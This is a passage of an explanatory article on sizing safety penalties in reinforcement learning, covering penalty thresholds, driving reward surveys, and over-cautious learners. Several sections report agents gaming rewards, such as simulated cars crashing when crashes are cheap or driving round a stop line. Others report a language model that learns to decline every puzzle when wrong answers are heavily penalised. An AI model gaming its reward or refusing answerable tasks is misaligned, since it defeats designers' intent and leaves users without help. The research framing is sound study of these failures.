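Distant dangers need larger penalties partly because the learner has longer to collect rewards before the penalty arrives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it can collect up to 63 in discounted reward over 100 steps, compared with 9.6 over ten. Discounting also shrinks the penalty itself. After 100 steps, the penalty counts for only 37% of its original size, so it takes a penalty of 173 to cancel a gain of 63. The one-time penalty needed would be the number of steps, $H$, times the range of rewards if there were no discounting, but with discounting it grows exponentially in $H$. A learner that discounts steeply can therefore need an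 enormous penalty for a slow-moving danger.

The threshold also depends on where zero lies in the reward scale. The cooling controller's rewards are never positive, because they count only bills and complaints. Suppose the worst interval costs €5, a burnt-out server room ends the run, and disaster follows within three intervals of the fatal decision. Then $P$ must exceed €5.15 per interval, equivalent to a lump sum of €515. Nearly all of that is needed because there are no bills or complaints after the fire, so with $P = 0$ the controller would earn zero, the highest possible reward, forever. In the opposite case, where every safe step earns at least 0.1 and no step earns more than 1, a disaster ten steps away needs no penalty, because the loss of future rewards is enough of a deterrent. A constant bonus for staying upright would similarly have built the safety goal into the task reward,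 so Thomas and colleagues removed it from their simulated robots' rewards.

The formula is conservative because it assumes that the safe alternative is as bad as possible. If staying safe earns 0.5 per step, no penalty is needed at $H = 10$, and a penalty of 0.37 per step is enough at $H = 100$. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same comparison to learning from a fixed set of recorded data, where it caps the estimated value of unsafe actions.

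### When a finite penalty gives the best safe policy

In deterministic systems, a penalty large enough to prevent failure does not distort the rest of the behaviour. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that if there is an upper bound on the time between losing control and failing, some finite penalty, and every larger one, makes the optimal policies of the penalised problem both safe and optimal among the safe ones. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty changes neither its return nor the ranking among safe policies.

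The proof uses the *viability kernel*, which is Massiani and colleagues' term for the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. Raising the penalty can make the value of every state outside the kernel arbitrarily low. Once leaving the kernel is always worse than staying in it, the optimal policy keeps the system inside.

One example is a robot on a shelf. It receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 if it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling off the edge. This reward is perverse, but it allows an exact solution. The shelf is one unit long, the robot's speed is 0.2, and a reward's weight falls by 63% per unit of time. If a fall lasts one unit of time, the one-off penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 for the best policy to be safe. This threshold rises to 39 for a fall of three units and 295 for a fall of five.

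A more realistic example is a simplified satellite, which fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. Its task is to reach a stable orbit at distance 10, and Massiani and colleagues computed the necessary penalty for different rewards with $\gamma = 0.6$:

- If the reward is 1 in the stable orbit itself and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough.
- If the reward is 1 whenever the satellite is within one unit of the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111. A satellite that is moving too fast to save still collects reward as it passes through.
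- If the reward instead subtracts 1 for high speed, plus a charge for using the thruster, the penalty has to be 136. Some states that the satellite could survive now look worse than states in which it is doomed.

The penalty needed depends partly on the task reward, so a designer who needs a huge penalty may do better to fix the reward first. Rewards that a system can still collect once failure is unavoidable raise the threshold, as do negative rewards for behaviour that is sometimes necessary to stay safe. Massiani and colleagues also suggest penalising the earlier of two linked unsafe states. If a failed coolant pump always ruins the servers an hour later, a penalty on the pump failure arrives twelve steps sooner and can be smaller.

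A large enough penalty is guaranteed to recover the best permitted policy only when the designer allows no failure at all. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a policy takes a risky action with probability $\theta$, its return and its risk are both $0.1\theta$, and the limit on risk is 0.01. The best permitted policy has $\theta = 0.1$. With a one-off penalty $P$, the score is $0.1\theta(1 - 0.1P)$, so the highest-scoring policy always takes the risky action if $P$ is below 10 and never takes it if $P$ is above 10. At exactly 10, every $\theta$ has the same score and the learner may end up with any of them, so no penalty singles out $\theta = 0.1$.

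### When actions have uncertain results

If even the most careful policy sometimes fails by chance, it incurs the penalty too, so the penalty's effect on the choice between two policies depends on the difference in their risk of failure. Suppose a risky action earns 1 more than a careful one. To make the careful action better, a one-off penalty must exceed 100 if the risky action raises the probability of failure by 1 percentage point, and 10,000 if it raises it by 0.01 percentage points. If the difference in risk can be arbitrarily small for the same gain, no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

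In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to actions with uncertain results, but it has this problem too. They call an action safe if the learner can afterwards keep the probability of ever failing below $p$, and they assume that any other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. This gives a penalty threshold only if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. But they also note that $q$ is never larger than $p$, so with discounting the condition cannot hold, and for rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty satisfies the inequality.

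Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with the difficulty by building the smallest difference in risk into the formula. They study tasks without discounting that end when the system reaches a final state, which is either a safe goal or an unsafe state. A policy is safe, in their definition, if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible from every starting point. That probability may still be well above zero. Their *Minmax penalty* uses three quantities:

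- the range of rewards, from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$;
- $L$, the longest expected time to finish, taken over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish eventually;
- $\kappa$, a measure of how far actions control outcomes. For each pair of policies, take the starting state in which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. $\kappa$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

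When results are certain, $\kappa$ is 1. It falls towards 0 as chance takes over. (Read literally, it is also 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two good routes around a wall, so the definition only works if it leaves out ties.) As a positive number, the Minmax penalty is

$$P_{\text{minmax}} = \max\left\{-r_{\min},\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{L}{\kappa}\right\}.$$

The main term comes from comparing a less safe policy's possible gain with its added risk of the penalty. If the range of rewards includes zero, the policy can gain at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})L$ in other rewards. From some starting state, it also raises the probability of incurring the penalty by at least $\kappa$. The less safe policy is therefore not optimal once $\kappa P$ exceeds the most it could gain.

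Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states. The system starts in $s_0$ and should reach the goal $s_3$, which it can reach only through $s_2$. The state $s_1$ is unsafe. Every step gives a reward of $-1$. In $s_0$, one action is meant to lead to $s_2$ and the other to $s_1$, but with probability $\eta$ each has the other's effect. In $s_2$, the system moves to the goal with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise stays where it is, whichever action it takes.

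With $\eta = 0$, reaching the goal takes two steps and costs 2. If entering $s_1$ costs only 1, like any other step, the optimal policy goes straight into the unsafe state because that ends the task at a lower cost. The penalty must be above 2, and the formula gives the same threshold with $L = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$.

For other values of $\eta$, the chain is simple enough to solve by hand. Both actions lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities, so the careful action is better whenever the penalty exceeds $1 + 1/(1-\eta)$, the expected cost of the route through $s_2$.

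| Chance η that an action has the other's effect | Control κ | Minmax penalty | Penalty that must be exceeded in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |

According to the 2023 theorem, any penalty above the Minmax value makes the optimal policy safe, and any penalty *below* it makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are. The chain is consistent with the first part but contradicts the second. At $\eta = 0.4$, a penalty of 3 is well below 10 and still gives the safest possible policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues themselves observed that near $\eta = 0.5$ a penalty calculated without $L$, and therefore smaller, was enough.

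The converse fails even more clearly when the safe goal is also the nearest. Suppose the goal is one step from the start, and the other action leads into a one-way passage that ends in a pit after two steps. Actions are deterministic, and each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Again $L = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the Minmax penalty is 2. The safe policy scores −1 and the unsafe one scores $-1-P$, so a penalty of 0.1 is enough to make the safe policy the only optimal one. The formula gives a penalty large enough for any task with rewards in the given range, which can be far larger than necessary for a particular task.

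A later poster with the same title, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. It uses the two measures of the environment to give upper and lower bounds on that penalty, instead of equating it with a formula, as the earlier version did. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard.

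### Estimating the penalty from experience

Computing $L$ and $\kappa$ takes knowledge of every policy's behaviour in every state, which a learner does not have. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore replace them with numbers that most learners already keep. A learner usually maintains an estimate $V(s)$ of the return it expects from each state. Their algorithm starts with all its records at zero and repeats these steps:

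1. Take an action and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Update the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and the lowest and highest value estimates, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$.
3. Set the penalty to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$, or to $-r_{\min}$ if that is larger.
4. If the new state is unsafe, replace its reward with minus the penalty, and then learn from the step as usual.

The algorithm uses the gap between the value estimates in place of $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})L$ and treats $\kappa$ as 1. When outcomes are partly random, every accidental failure lowers the value estimates and so raises the penalty. In a small grid with lava, the learned penalty did grow as the researchers made the moves less reliable.

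The estimate can still be too low or too high. $V_{\min}$ reflects the policy that the learner is following, while the theory requires the value of the worst possible policy. In the four-state chain with $\eta = 0$, a learner that has settled on walking into the unsafe state assigns the start a value of −1. The gap is then 1, so the penalty stays at 1 and walking into the unsafe state remains optimal. The estimate is too high where failure is already certain. A state that is one step, with reward −1, from an unavoidable crash has a value of about $-1-P$, so the gap exceeds $P$ and the penalty rises. The higher penalty lowers the value further, and without discounting this cycle never stops.

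In practice, exploration and errors in the estimates may keep the penalty from getting stuck. In their main experiment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a *Safety Gym* task in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal among hazards, made harder by ending the episode at the first collision. They added their penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. They compared this version with plain TRPO, which received −1 for a collision, and with two methods that work from a cost limit, which they set to zero. Over ten runs each, the three comparison methods learned to rush towards the goal and kept colliding relatively often. The version with the estimated penalty had a far lower failure rate but also a lower return, partly because the reward favours heading straight for the goal. Its lower failure rate than plain TRPO mostly confirms that a penalty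 of 1 was too small for this task. The result is more impressive against the cost-limit methods, because they were explicitly set to avoid collisions.

The estimated penalty's advantage narrowed in the original task, where unsafe states are not final because the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. The penalty still led to less unsafe behaviour during training than the other methods, which had a cost limit of 25 in this task, but the robot struggled to do the task while avoiding hazards. Most of the cooling controller's hot intervals are also unsafe states that are not final.

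The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes the algorithm, which uses the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates as the penalty and adds no settings for the designer to tune. This rule of thumb adapts to the scale of the rewards and looks more useful than the exact formula.

### Safe in the end, but not on the way there

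All these thresholds concern the optimal policy, which a learner doesn't have until it has finished learning. The $\epsilon$-greedy cooling controller still picks "off" about three times a day, whether $P$ is 10 or a billion. A learner without a model of its environment must also enter an unsafe state before the penalty affects it. In the *ROSARL* algorithm, for example, the penalty starts at zero and rises partly in response to failures.

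Thomas and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the learner learn from predicted failures. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead from states it has visited, and applies the penalty to predicted violations as well as actual ones. It computes $P$ from the formula, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. On four simulated walking and running robots, it achieved returns similar to or better than those of methods without a model, with a fraction of the violations. Some violations remained because the algorithm begins by collecting data with random actions and its model is inaccurate at first.

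Their guarantee is also for a more cautious algorithm than the one they ran. In the theorem, the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the learner values each action by the worst of them. In the experiments, they averaged over the predictions instead because using the worst case worked less well, probably by making the learner too cautious to explore.

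Many algorithms still choose actions with some randomness after learning. Soft actor-critic, the widely used method that Thomas and colleagues built on, rewards the policy for staying random and chooses actions much as Boltzmann sampling does. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show that no finite penalty can make such algorithms learn the strictly safe policy, because every action keeps some probability. If a safe action is better than an unsafe one by five times the temperature, the learner still picks the unsafe one 0.7% of the time, or about twice in a 288-step day. A large enough penalty can bring the policy as close to safe as the designer wants. Above a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is also the right one, so an operator can switch off sampling after training, though the learner still samples during training.

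*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) trains a language model for emotional support conversations and penalises responses that do not use a safety strategy when the user is at high risk. In theory, the share of safe responses approaches 100% as the penalty grows without limit. The paper presents this result as motivation, not a guarantee, because its penalties are finite and its exploration is $\epsilon$-greedy. In the final policy, safe strategies had the advantage in 90.8% of high-risk samples.

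The formulas also need inputs that a designer rarely has. The range of rewards is the easiest to find, since the designer writes the reward function. The time to disaster, $H$, is much harder, because finding it means knowing when a situation has become hopeless. Suppose the designer believes $H$ is 10 and sets $P$ to 0.2 per step, nearly double the threshold for rewards from 0 to 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If an unsafe action actually takes 100 steps to end in disaster, it can collect up to 63 in discounted reward first, and the lump sum of 20 is discounted to only 7. An action that destroys the system can then score 56 points higher than a safe one that earns nothing, and the designer may not discover the mistake for 100 steps.

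## What goes wrong when the penalty is too small?

A penalty makes an unsafe outcome less attractive but doesn't forbid it, so the best policy accepts the outcome whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. In the cooling example, the aggressive policy saves €60 a day more than the middling one and causes 16 more hot intervals, a saving of €3.75 for each extra hot interval. With a penalty of €3.80, the best policy leaves the servers hot for four intervals a day. With a penalty of €3.70 or €1, it leaves them hot for 20. A designer who triples the penalty from €1 to €3 sees no improvement and may wrongly conclude that penalties don't work here.

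### A crashed car or a parked one

The best-documented cases come from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, so the team got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the researchers.

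They then worked out the return of two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

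Four of the nine show how this happens:

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Return if the car crashes halfway | Return if it stays parked | Return if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving through a town | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

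(For the crash in the crowd, the survey's appendix prints −516, which leaves out the speed term, but its later results match −2,342.)

Whether a penalty is large enough depends on what the other rewards add up to. On the roundabout, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second, so a fifth of a second of driving at the maximum reward offsets the collision penalty of 10. The intersection reward has the same penalty but passes the test, because nothing else in it is worth more than about a point.

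The returns depend on assumptions. For example, when a paper did not give the length of a drive, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre. They expected other reasonable assumptions to leave the overall result unchanged, which is easy to believe given how wide the gaps are in the last two rows.

In all nine cases a successful drive still scored highest, so a car that never made mistakes would score no higher by crashing. The flaw matters when the car can make mistakes and has to choose between a risky drive and staying put.

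### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but that alone does not make them strict. A reward can rank a certain crash below parking and still accept a high risk of one. Knox and colleagues measured this with an *indifference point*, the probability of success $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

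Here $G$ is the return of a whole drive. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

If the car is more likely to succeed than this, the reward favours driving. To turn $p$ into a distance, note that there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and that the crashed trip itself covers half the route. For a route of length $L$,

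$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L.$$

If a successful 10 km trip is worth 100, staying parked is worth 0 and a crashed trip is worth −100, then driving and parking are worth the same when the probability of a crash is $p = 100/200 = 0.5$. The designer has therefore accepted one crash for every successful trip, or one every 15 km if a crashed trip covers half the distance on average, even though a penalty of −100 might have seemed severe. To accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km, the designer would have to make a crashed trip worth about −5 million, because each crash would have to balance about 50,000 successful trips worth 100 each.

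The survey's two stricter rewards allow one crash every 0.11 km at the intersection and every 1.02 km in the crowd. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions of American drivers, and estimated that a 16- or 17-year-old over the legal alcohol limit crashes 37 times as often as a sober one. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

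On the intersection reward's scale, where a successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than waiting, a standard of one crash per 500,000 km needs a penalty of about 45 million. The actual penalty was 10. The comparison is slightly unfair because crossing 20 metres of intersection is more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving, but that probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

### Why designers choose small penalties

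Researchers mostly find these numbers by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the learner drove acceptably.

Designers tend to set the penalty too small because a beginner crashes a lot. Suppose a completed 10 km trip is worth +100. A learner that completes half of its trips breaks even when a crashed trip is worth −100. If a crashed trip is worth −5 million, the learner does better to stay parked until it can crash on fewer than one trip in 50,000, and a parked car learns nothing about driving. So the designer lowers the penalty until the car moves. The lower penalty suits the learner's skill at that time, but it usually stays in place after the learner has improved.

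Knox and colleagues accept that a large collision penalty can stop an agent from learning early in training, but deny that this justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. The true value should be based on the risk people are willing to accept, not on what helps the agent learn.

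One way to choose the penalty is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger and the only danger is one death, a reward in dollars favours driving when the risk of death is below 1 in 580,000. This still puts a price on a life, but people can argue about whether $11.6 million is right, which is hard to do with a penalty of −10 that has no unit.

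### What cars do when crashes are cheap

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how learners behave under different penalties. The researchers trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car a random collision coefficient $C$ between 0 and 1. A collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, carried a penalty of $C(1 + 0.1v)$, while reaching the next waypoint earned a reward of 0.25. Each car received its coefficient as an input, so a single policy could learn to drive carefully when the coefficient was high and carelessly when it was low.

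At 10 m/s, a car with a coefficient below 0.1 loses less than 0.2 in a collision, which is less than it earns at the next waypoint. Pairs in which both cars had such low coefficients made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a coefficient below 0.1, compared with about 19% expected by chance. The other car's coefficient made little difference. A low penalty therefore also endangers careful drivers, presumably because one driver can't always avoid another.

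Cars left the road more often when the penalty coefficient for hitting its edge was near zero, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suspect that even a small penalty is enough to deter cars from hitting the edge because they gain little by doing so. This agrees with the idea of a minimum safe penalty above which the best behaviour stops changing.

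A penalty can also be zero by accident. The cars in this experiment lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only their own lane, and some learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. A larger penalty for crossing the line would only have made this detour more attractive. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate simulator, and about 16% involved the same detour.

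### Have rewards improved since the survey?

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on newer work, but some recent rewards are simple enough to put through its test. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for reaching the destination and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With parking at 0, and counting only these final rewards, the break-even points are:

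| Outcome | Reward for success | Reward for the collision | Share of trips that can end this way before parking scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision (*Risk-Aware*) | 100 | −50 | 2 in 3 |
| Hitting a vehicle (*Ethics-Aware*) | 25 | −10 | 5 in 7 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (*Ethics-Aware*) | 25 | −15 | 5 in 8 |

Both rewards also have terms that apply at every step, which would shift these figures. The safer learning methods that both papers study may also restrain the car in ways that the reward does not show. On their own, though, these rewards are about as lenient as those from before 2021.

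The closest thing to a sequel is a new way of testing rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a team that includes Knox, propose a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's judgement. The person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the reward ranks the same pairs by expected return. Leaving ties aside, the score is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

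which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one driving example, the reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of its trips averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above parking. Suppose a person ranks the safe trip first, then parking, then the 10% risk, then the certain crash. The reward matches the person's ranking on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. That is fairly high for a reward that favours driving with a 10% crash risk over staying parked. The score counts every disagreement equally, so a designer also has to check which pairs are ranked wrongly.

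The score seems to help people who tune rewards by hand. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Learners trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the score and 20% otherwise. With five or six people in each group, the size of that difference is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

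### When hitting the obstacle beats waiting for it

A collision penalty that looks large enough for a single decision can be too small for a long wait. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait. If the reward subtracts something for every moment of delay, the total delay penalty eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle yields a higher reward than waiting.

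Suppose the reward for the 10 km trip also subtracts one point per second of delay, and a van blocks the road just before the destination. Waiting $w$ seconds and then arriving scores $100 - w$, while hitting the van ends the trip with a score of −100. Once the expected wait exceeds 200 seconds, the collision scores higher. The roundabout reward in the survey subtracted one point per second and 10 points for a collision, so with no prospect of the road clearing, only ten seconds of waiting lost as many points as a crash. The town reward subtracted 50 points for either a collision or running out of time.

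Abouelazm and colleagues argue that changing the weights may ease this problem but does not fully solve it. Without discounting, they are right in principle, because if an obstacle never moves, the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds any finite collision penalty. In practice, if the car loses one point per second, a collision penalty of 5 million would keep it waiting for 58 days. Discounting also limits the total penalty for waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the car loses only 100 points in total even if it waits forever, so any larger collision penalty is enough to keep it where it is.

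The designer can also change the penalty for waiting. The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes a small time penalty that applies only while the car is moving or accelerating, so the car incurs no time penalty for standing still.

### Charging for risk before the collision

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, trace the problem to the timing of the penalty. If only the collision itself costs anything, a near miss scores as well as a careful drive, and the learner gets no warning in the seconds before contact. Their reward puts a price on those seconds and ranks the goals of driving:

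- **How the drive ends.** A good arrival earns 50, leaving the road costs 50, and a collision costs between 25 and 50 depending on speed. Running out of time costs nothing, so the car has no deadline to beat.
- **Traffic rules.** Each step that breaks a rule costs 1.
- **Progress and risk.** These rank equally. Driving towards the goal earns up to 1 per step, and risk costs up to about 1.
- **Driving style, then comfort.** Keeping to the lane and the desired speed has a weight of 0.25, and smoothness has a weight of 0.0625.

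The risk term depends partly on fixed clearances around each vehicle and partly on the vehicles' speeds. When one car follows another, the reward uses the gap needed in the worst case, where the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the learner's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. At 6 m/s, the top speed in the tests, that gap is 7.4 metres, or 9.7 metres for a stationary obstacle. The penalty rises as the car gets closer than that. For crossing traffic, the penalty depends instead on the time to a collision, starting at seven seconds and reaching its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

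They tested the reward in CARLA, a driving simulator, on intersections without traffic lights that the learner had not seen in training. The comparison that isolates the risk term is with the same reward without it:

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road, without → with | Reached the goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
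| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about 40% relative to the earlier rate. However, cars that kept their distance from traffic left the road more often, which offset nearly half of that gain. Counting both kinds of accident, failures fell by about 11 or 12 points. More cars reached the goal at every traffic density, but they still collided on a fifth to two fifths of their drives, so they are far from ready for real streets.

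The experiment provides little evidence about the blocked road, because all the versions compared left running out of time unpunished and almost no drive ended that way. The published weights also penalize waiting. A stationary car receives a penalty of 0.125 per step for missing its desired speed, so without discounting, 200 steps of standing still add up to the same penalty as the gentlest collision.

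The ranking is also applied through weights in a sum, so enough of a lower goal can still outweigh a higher one. The 2024 review describes a stricter alternative that considers the goals one at a time in order of importance, but the designer then has to choose a threshold for each. Abouelazm and colleagues avoided giving progress the lowest weight in their sum, because the learner might then learn to stay still. Their end-of-trip rewards are still lenient by the survey's test. A good arrival earns 50 and a collision at full speed earns −50, so if we ignore the rewards along the way, driving scores the same on average as staying parked when half of all trips end in such a collision.

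## What goes wrong when the penalty is too large?

With penalties in the millions, the lenient driving rewards would have been strict enough, but very large penalties cause other problems. The learner may do nothing, or learn the task much more slowly. A rare, enormous penalty can mask all the smaller rewards in the data. The learner may also find a way to avoid the penalty while still causing the harm.

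### Why a beginner does better to stand still

Suppose a success pays 100, a failure costs a penalty $P$, standing still scores 0, and the system currently succeeds with probability $q$. Acting scores $100q - P(1-q)$ on average, which beats standing still only if

$$P < \frac{100q}{1-q}.$$

| Chance of success (q) | Penalty at which standing still becomes better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
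| 0.9 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 |

A penalty of 5,000 works for an expert that succeeds 99% of the time, because the expert still averages about 50 per attempt. A learner that succeeds 90% of the time averages −410 with the same penalty, so its best choice for now is to do nothing, and then it never gets the practice it needs to reach 99%.

A language model can avoid penalties by answering "I don't know", just as a coding agent can avoid them by making no more edits. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small language model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. By the same calculation as above, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

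| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right at which answering pays | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | Answered almost everything, about 15% of it wrongly |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | Gave under 2% wrong answers; declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Gave under 1% wrong answers; declined about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones |
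| 20 | 95% | Declined everything |

Between the last two rows, the required accuracy rises by only four percentage points, but the behaviour changes completely. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly learned to decline everything too. About 80 steps into training, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, and this rate did not fall back to 10% until step 300. When Mohamadi and colleagues graded the same model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, whereas a model that declines everything averages zero. A good policy for a penalty of 20 therefore existed, but training with that penalty failed to find it.

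The size at which a penalty becomes too large depends on the learner and the task. On competition mathematics, a penalty of 10 was not too large for a bigger model that had already had a short warm-up. The model declined only 34% of the problems, and its wrong answers fell to 2.75%, compared with 11.4% for a model trained without a penalty.

### Why the standstill lasts

An agent that does nothing also gets a weaker training signal to start acting again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a language model that answers with probability $\sigma(v)$ and otherwise abstains. Here $v$ is a number that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The updates to $v$ shrink with the slope of $\sigma$, which is $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. The slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the questions and 0.01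 when it answers one in a hundred.

If answering everything loses points on average at the start, the model answers less and less, and the updates shrink. Designers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull weakens too. According to the paper, the model can still escape, but exponentially late.

A learner can also become too cautious if it generalises too broadly from early accidents. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a small grid island to a goal. Stepping into the water ended the episode with a large negative reward. A standard learner came to assign low values to every cell, including those well away from the shore, and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest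 water as an input, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal under the same penalty, so the penalty was too large only for the learner without that information.

Since few real systems come with such an input, Mani and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the agent's own experience, how many steps away the next unsafe state is. They tested it on a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen without dropping it. Adding the predictions to a standard algorithm raised its final return from about 4,150 to 7,180 and reduced drops during training from about 6,670 to 4,800. These figures are averages over five runs, and the returns varied a lot between runs. The method also misses dangers that develop slowly. If the agent has just started down a long path that it can't leave and that ends in an unsafe state, the network rates its position as safe because the unsafe state is still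 many steps away.

The algorithm in that test uses a cost limit, and lowering the limit has much the same effect as raising a penalty. With a limit of 0.01, or one drop per 100 episodes, the hand learned not to move. Mani and colleagues also tried periodically resetting the island agent so that it would forget its early accidents. The resets led to many more failures and improved its performance little.

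### Two older penalty sweeps

Even a penalty small enough to let the learner succeed eventually can slow its learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues showed this in 2023 in a small grid with a goal, a wall and some lava. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and on a quarter of the moves a random action replaced the chosen one. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones made the learner take longer to settle on a policy. The penalty that their algorithm estimated was a good compromise between safety and learning speed. They plotted learning times only on a relative scale, so the size of the delay is unclear.

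Large penalties probably cause this delay by making the learner's estimates noisier. After each new result, this learner moved its estimate 10% of the way towards that result. With a penalty of 5, a single fall into the lava lowers an action's estimated value by about 0.5, which is half the reward for reaching the goal. If the action was good and the fall was bad luck, the learner then needs many more tries to correct the estimate.

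Some tasks have no good compromise. SafeLife is a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent has a job to do in the grid, and a penalty coefficient determines how much it loses for disturbing other living patterns. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes what happened on three kinds of job as the coefficient varied:

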